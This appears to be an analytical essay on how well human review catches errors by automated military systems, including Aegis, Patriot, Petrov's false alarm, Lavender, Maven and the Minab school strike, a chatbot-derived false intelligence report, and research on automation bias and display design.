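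Crootof is right that the screen showed a fighter, but the crew had entered that label. The radar operators also could not tell how big an aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues are right that the computer held correct data, but those data were not enough to identify the aircraft, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis gave the crew no identification to accept or reject. Limiting the crew to vetoing launches that Aegis proposed would not necessarily have saved the airliner, since nothing in the computer marked it as civilian.

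The altitude error is harder to explain. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical officers who advised Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously makes the evidence fit. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking his own console. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

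The captain, Will Rogers, was mostly watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. The tapes did not record what he did at his console, so nobody can establish whether he called up the correct altitude.

Other people had doubts. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. The control room had an airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members remembered deciding that the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight and telling a superior, who did not remember hearing them.

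Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. According to Crowe's endorsement of the Department of Defense report, he could not let the aircraft come much closer than 10 miles without losing the chance for a second shot and risking an Iranian missile. At the airliner's speed, waiting gained him about a minute and a half. The false reports of a descent reached him during that time, so waiting left him with worse information.

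The senior officers disagreed about how much the reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist of Central Command wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered warnings. In terms of the cost-ratio rule, Crowe thought the probability of an attack already exceeded the low threshold that suits a ship defending itself.

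Crowe's argument gives too little weight to the airliner's climb. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. The false report of a descent also appeared in the first public account, in which Crowe said the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

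### Patriot, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

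Patriot's computer chose the symbol by checking the track against criteria that included its flight profile and lack of a reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The descending Tornado met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

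The crew had little other evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if the fault had disabled the whole transponder.

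US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticised those rules. It also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have risked their lives if the Tornado had been a missile.

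In April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If the same interference misled all three sites, their agreement was little stronger evidence of a missile than one site's judgement alone.

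The units had kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard, but the order to make them ready let the system fire automatically. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who gave the order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. Patriot therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The error rate per engagement is far higher because enemy missiles were so rare. These figures leave out any false tracks that crews caught, so they do not show how often human review worked.

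The crews also had little reason to expect such errors. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that the warnings did not reach operator training or procedures. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

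### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argue that two services can develop opposite habits around similar machines. They describe the Army as biased towards the system, citing its automatic default and routine drills. They describe the Navy as biased towards people because several sailors identify each track. The Army's confidence in Patriot dated from the 1991 Gulf War, whereas a Navy training manual from the same year warned sailors that transponder equipment might be faulty.

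The clear difference between the two services' instructions does not explain the shootdowns very well. The Navy manual came out three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it is poor evidence of how that crew had trained. Under the manual, sailors were also to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, so a Tornado with a dead transponder would have been in danger under that rule too.

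The Patriot crew and the adviser on the *Vincennes* made similar mistakes. The crew trusted the computer's classification, and the adviser trusted a colleague's report that he could have checked at a glance. Adding people to a control room protects against such mistakes only if some of them look at the original data.

The Navy's greater reliance on people has not prevented later errors. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Several problems, some systemic, contributed to the shootdown and a near miss, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

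### The Soviet warning of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A computer processing early-warning satellite data reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the Soviet leadership before the missiles arrived. He told them it was a false alarm.

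In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for treating the alarm as false. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar had detected nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because radar could not detect missiles below the horizon. He put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the alarm when the satellites' sensors registered it as rocket exhaust.

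A calculation with invented numbers shows why seeing only five missiles was a good reason for doubt. Suppose the United States attacks on one night in 100,000, and the system always detects an attack but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, but nearly all false alarms would show so few, the chance falls to about 0.05%. Petrov put the chance much higher, at 50%, but relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad that autumn, and he did not know how often the new system failed.

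His success is weak evidence of what other officers would have done. Even if only one officer in 20 would have dismissed the alarm, there was a 5% chance that one of them would be on duty that night. Petrov thought he was unusual. He had trained as an engineer and knew the system well, whereas he described his colleagues as professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. The case is also famous because it ended well, whereas a false alarm that an officer passed on and that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

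Petrov's reasons could also have misled him. A small first strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership would have looked much like the false alarm, and he might have dismissed that too. His distrust of a new system would probably have faded after a few years without errors, as people's distrust of other reliable machines does.

### What could have prevented the errors

The table compares the four cases on the conditions for a useful override:

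| | *Vincennes* | Tornado | F/A-18 | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Correct altitude on consoles, wrong altitude in spoken reports | A missile symbol, no transponder reply and a poor link to headquarters | A false missile track, accepted at three stations | A satellite alarm that radar had not confirmed |
| Time | Under 4 minutes for the captain, during a gun battle | About 1 minute | Very short, as with any ballistic missile warning | A few minutes |
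| Authority | Captain could hold fire | Crew could hold fire | Director could leave launchers on standby or abort | Could report a false alarm |
| Skill | Adviser was experienced but did not check his console | Crew had not trained to recognise false alarms | Director forgot or did not know that "ready" would fire | Knew the system and its weaknesses |

Everyone had the authority to stop or question the action. Petrov's main advantages were that he knew why the system might be wrong and that dismissing the alarm did not expose his own bunker to a missile seconds away.

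A better threshold would have helped most with the Tornado. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have kept the missile symbol off the screen, at the risk of missing a weapon that Iraq was not known to have. For the Persian Gulf, Fogarty proposed treating aircraft flying to or from Iran as harmless only if they crossed above 25,000 feet. That rule alone would not have protected Flight 655, which was cleared only to 14,000 feet. Airlines would also have had to change their routes, as Fogarty recommended.

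The operating mode mattered most for the F/A-18. In semi-automatic mode, making the launchers ready would not have fired a missile. The crew would have had another chance to notice the mistake, although people who believed a missile was coming might have fired anyway. Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because a person had already decided to fire. The same is probably true of the Tornado, since the British account says the crew launched the missile themselves.

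Better displays would have helped the *Vincennes* crew. Fogarty recommended a query zone that automatically follows the selected aircraft, which would probably have prevented the F-14 report. He also recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen, which would have let Rogers see the aircraft climbing while he watched the gunboats. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, along with psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

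The Defense Science Board called for giving Patriot operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. More control alone would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they could already hold fire but had almost no information that contradicted the symbol. They needed a better link to headquarters and a transponder reply from the aircraft. The officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's transponder by radio after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for any transponder failure. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew in time to use the procedures for returning without a working transponder.

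## Target lists and intelligence reports: reviews at high volume

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Officers who approve a target list or act on an intelligence report often have hours or days, which should help them catch mistakes. But a list may contain thousands of names or buildings, and the officers may have no information beyond what misled the system. The best-known cases are from Gaza, Iran and Somalia, and from a planned raid on a Chinese ship. The armed forces involved have published little about them, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

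### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the cut-off score for potential targets and moved it as the demand for targets changed. At its longest, the list held about 37,000 names.

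According to the same officers, the army checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's description of these reviewers as a "rubber stamp".

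Checking a target's sex catches an error only if the software has picked a woman. A man who shares a militant's name, or who uses a phone that once belonged to one, passes the check however carefully the reviewer does it. A better check would have taken much longer but was feasible. At ten minutes a name, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 days for 30 analysts working eight hours a day.

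The 10% error rate also applies only to the cut-off at which the army measured it. If officers lower the cut-off and double the length of the list, and only 60% of the new names are right, a quarter of the whole list is wrong, although people may still quote 10%. A force that changes its cut-off therefore has to repeat the check.

+972's sources said the army also accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. These limits could matter more than the reviewers' accuracy, because checking names did not change how many deaths the army would accept when a name was correct. A limit of 15 would allow up to 1,500 bystander deaths across 100 strikes. If 10 of the 100 targets were misidentified, a reviewer who caught all 10 errors would save those 10 people and up to 150 bystanders, but the limit would still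 allow up to 1,350 bystander deaths in the other 90 strikes. Actual deaths per strike may have been well below the limit.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also doubt that operators judged names in seconds. In December 2024, The Washington Post described Lavender as producing a percentage score and reported a debate within the military about whether people were scrutinising AI recommendations enough. The military told the newspaper that such tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

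The disagreement may partly reflect a gap between rules and practice, since officers can skip an independent examination that their army requires. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would help settle the matter, but the Israeli military has not released any.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission has since reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) put the death toll at 168 or more. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan,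 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

The school building once stood inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall separating the two went up some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. In 2019, a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The images used for the strike were seven years old.

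The analyst noticed that the record was wrong, as a human check is supposed to do. The failure came afterwards, because the correction stayed in a system that nobody consulted when choosing targets. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. An automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

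*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 18 March 2026) disputed early reports that AI had chosen the school. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one that analysts select in advance. It was probably on a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers also examine. Reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

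Those reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the wall and the school's separate entrance. But reviewers usually request one only when something looks odd, and nothing in the outdated file did. A separate process called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. Nobody has publicly established whether Central Command used it, although one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

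Reports in September and October attributed a larger role to AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Erfan writes that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI were all contributing causes. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI, therefore overstates the finding. The cuts included the civilian-protection staff whom Hegseth had removed against senior officers' advice. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

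These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Maven took the site from the official database, people made the original mistake and the software repeated it while working as designed. A reviewer may then have treated Maven's recommendation as independent confirmation, although it added no new information. That would be over-reliance on AI even without a fault in Maven. The over-reliance would be more serious if staff had dropped slower checks because they had Maven, since those checks might have found the school.

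The Pentagon's findings would show which of these happened, but it had not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The US military has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike either, though Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. That is consistent with both Albergotti's account and Bloomberg's, so it does little to explain why nobody noticed the school.

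### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, reports 13,500 US strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

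Many people review targets at once, and much of the reviewing happens beforehand, so the number of strikes in a day does not show how long anyone spent on each target. If checking a building against new images and public sources takes two hours, a list of 1,000 buildings takes 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour days of work. A command would struggle to fit that into the last 48 hours before a war, but Central Command had been compiling its list for decades, so it would have been short of time only if it left the checks until the end. Buildings don't move, unlike mobile launchers, against which speed is most useful. Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings mentioned the school.

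Spot checks would probably have missed the Minab error too. If Minab had been the only wrong entry among 1,000, a reviewer who checked 50 targets at random would have had a 5% chance of picking it. That one error would have led to the deaths of more than 120 children even though 99.9% of the list was accurate.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven system, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. A shortage of trained people would weaken any review, with or without AI.

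### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software since February. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's 22 September report on them. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

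These changes address the weakness that Minab exposed, because the software can now flag a building that a reviewer with an old file would not have questioned. They could also reduce the number of buildings reviewers need to examine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed buildings have become civilian, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5% of the others. Analysts then examine about 59 buildings instead of 1,000, which at two hours each takes about 118 hours instead of 2,000. The software still misses one civilian building, and analysts may trust its listing more than before because the software has apparently checked it.

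How well this works depends on error rates that nobody has published and on what happens after a flag. Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's official databases, so an analyst who stops a strike on a school still has to make sure somebody changes the record. Otherwise the school may be on the next list. Some defence officials and outside experts remain worried about outdated intelligence for this reason.

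### How fast and how accurate Maven is

Published figures on Maven's speed are more impressive than those on its accuracy. Albergotti writes that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If the same 20 soldiers divided those decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

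Saving labour weakens human review. When 2,000 people assembled a target list, many of them handled the underlying evidence and had some chance of noticing that it was wrong. Twenty people can approve as many targets, but without most of those incidental checks. An armed force can use some of the time it saves for deliberate checks, if it doesn't spend it all on more targets.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60% and fell below 30% in snow. The earliest models, which the Pentagon introduced in 2017, were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10%, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Models have improved a great deal since then. These figures measure how well the software recognises objects in pictures, not how often it raised false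 alarms or how many of its recommendations in Iran were right. Better recognition would not have saved the school, because the error concerned what the building was used for, and the pictures were seven years old.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

If AI made targeting more precise, as its supporters argue, civilian deaths should fall once a force starts to use it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for such an effect in Somalia. The study comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and appeared on 18 November together with a version for The Intercept. It takes December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition models at a Somali air base, and compares the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

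| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

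The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that wide would still occur about a quarter of the time.

A larger difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without any AI. Some of the looser rules also applied during the last part of the "before" period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

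The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. He acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across many cases. His conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is fair, but these data could not have shown a modest benefit. If Maven had prevented ten deaths, additional deaths under the looser rules could easily have hidden that. Still, the increase in strikes is what one would expect from a system meant to find more targets and attack them faster. If Maven did contribute to that increase, it could have made each strike slightly safer and still have contributed to more deaths.

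Shabibi also describes one attack in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

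If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, and people concluded that it was hostile. A better detector gives commanders more detections to judge, often without more evidence to judge them by. During a raid, a commander might also have taken the alert itself as a sign of danger, although it showed only that something was on the road.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it, one of whom said that it "almost started a war".

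Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's finding that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was really carrying.

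Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that it rested on the chatbot's reading of the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the military then called off the operation. Nobody has explained publicly who asked for the closer look, or why. It may have been a routine step before a dangerous operation, which would probably catch the next false report too, or it may have come from one officer's chance doubt, which might not.

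Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That seems reasonable for the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. It is less apt for the officers who planned the raid, who may not have known that AI was involved and so could have been trusting a colleague and a familiar document. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the standard format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence report. An officer who trusts such reports because trained analysts usually check them will trust this one too much.

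Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. With a label such as "a chatbot identified this cargo", readers would have known what to check, but CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output.

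The officials who stopped the raid checked the evidence behind the finished product, which reviewers at Minab apparently did not do. They had the advantage of considering one operation rather than 1,000 targets, and the danger of a clash with China gave them an obvious reason to be careful. Their success does not show that human review usually works in such cases, because a false report that leads to a raid on an empty ship may come to light, but one that only wastes a week of surveillance may never do so.

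### When reviewers see only what the system saw

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss an error if it lies in information that they share with the system. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong ones. In 15 cases the database is out of date, and in the other 5 the software has misread a good picture. The reviewers see the same database entries and pictures as the software:

| Review | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets left |
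|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of misread pictures | 4 | 16 |
| Catches every misread picture | 5 | 15 |
| Catches 80% of misread pictures, and new satellite images expose 10 of the outdated entries | 14 | 6 |

More time or better training could at most make the first review as good as the second, which catches one more error. Reviewing new images catches ten more. The main problem here is missing evidence, whereas the overloaded drone analyst described earlier had the right evidence but only 49 seconds to look at it. A force needs to know which problem it has before it spends money on more reviewers.

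The reviewers' record could also mislead their commander. In the first row, they reject only 4 of 1,000 targets. A commander who takes each approval as confirmation will think the system is right 99.6% of the time, when it is right 98% of the time and the list contains five times as many errors as the reviewers found. The commander may then decide that such an accurate system needs fewer reviewers or less time per target. The reviewers almost never find anything wrong, so they have little reason to object, and approval can become a formality even if no one is lazy or intends it.

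The location of the missing evidence differed from case to case. Public listings and a 2019 note held evidence that could have saved the school, and the ship's manifest presumably contradicted the chatbot. At Barisha, the commander may have had nothing to consult in the time available, and the only safeguard would have been a rule for handling unidentified vehicles. For Lavender, reviewers would have needed to open the files behind each name, which +972's sources said the army did not require.

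## Displays, checks and training that change how people override

Giving reviewers more evidence, as the US military did when it changed Maven after Minab, does not guarantee better overrides. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that changing the display or procedure helped people rely on AI more appropriately in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Many measures make people accept more advice, or less, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

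### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score is quick to read and should help reviewers see which cases need a longer look, but it may not improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. A score is therefore most useful to an analyst who can check doubtful cases against another source, such as a second sensor. The score also has to be calibrated, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high.

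Explanations are meant to let people check the AI's reasoning. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas.

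Changing the amount of detail in an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Romeo and Conti found that very simple explanations could make people more vulnerable to wrong advice, while complex ones added to their mental load. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model raised confidence in its answers but did not help people recognise the wrong ones. The same could happen to an analyst reading a paragraph about a suspected command post.

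### Showing what each source says

A display could also show a separate verdict for each data source, so that an analyst sees that the video suggests a launcher but the radar suggests an ordinary truck. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) tested this idea with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave everyone an overall verdict. Half of the participants also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the written specifications. Half of each group also received explanations.

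| Share of all decisions | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The fuller display raised accuracy by about five percentage points, to 66.9%, because people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. They would still have done better by always following it. The display reduced wrong rejections by 7.2 points and increased wrong acceptances by 2.0. If wrongly accepting advice is more than 3.6 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the fuller display made the overall result worse.

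Showing separate verdicts increased acceptance when they agreed but did not change people's decisions when they disagreed, which is when the display should have been most useful. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. In real systems, agreement between independent sensors is evidence of accuracy, so the participants' reaction would be reasonable there unless both verdicts relied on the same outdated database entry. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability, but they have not tested either change.

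Showing the age of the data is also an untested proposal. A date beside the picture takes a second to read and might have alerted the Minab reviewers that their images were seven years old. But if most entries are old, people will probably stop noticing the dates. A rule that blocks approval until somebody obtains a newer picture would be harder to ignore, but a new picture takes hours or days. Some evidence supports naming sources. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

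A display needs to show clearly why evidence counts against a recommendation. Some students in Manzey's study opened the reading that contradicted the aid and still missed the contradiction. The message "This flow is too low for the suggested fault" would have been harder to miss than the number alone.

### Information without a recommendation

Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their Tomahawk prototype so that controllers would judge the missiles themselves. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared displays with and without recommendations in emergency medicine. They asked 35 doctors and other medical providers to decide, under time pressure, whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants had either no AI help, a display that organised the patient's information, or that display plus recommendations,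 75% of which were right.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the combination of information and recommendations was clearly better than no AI. The last comparison was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out recommendations is a mistake. Neither display made people slower.

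The recommendations appeared only after participants had heard the whole case, and by then most had chosen an answer. In 134 of 408 decisions, they had moved on before seeing the recommendation. Participants changed 15 wrong answers to right ones after a correct recommendation appeared, and changed two answers to wrong ones after an incorrect one. These changes helped overall, but they don't explain the whole gain. Final answers given before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, against 55% with information alone, although the two displays were the same up to that point. Part of this gap arises because the 64% excludes early mistakes that participants later corrected, and some of it may be chance.

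Even with the same display, the AI's recommendations could be harder to override on a real ward. One trainee surgeon worried about going against the AI in practice, and other participants feared legal consequences. Mastrianni and colleagues also note that an early recommendation can influence more of the decision but is based on less information.

### Judging first and forced checks

If analysts record their own judgment before they see the AI's, the AI can't influence that initial judgment. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another experiment, on medical diagnosis, seeing the advice first improved accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. People who judged first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes.

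People are more likely to keep their own answer when they are confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's prediction. When the two answers differed, people adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident. This tendency to keep confident answers is useful only if confident people are usually right.

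Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation takes time because the analyst has to work out every case. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came first. Judging first therefore suits planned strikes better than missile defence. A force short of analysts could require it for a random tenth of cases, which would also show what people decide without the AI.

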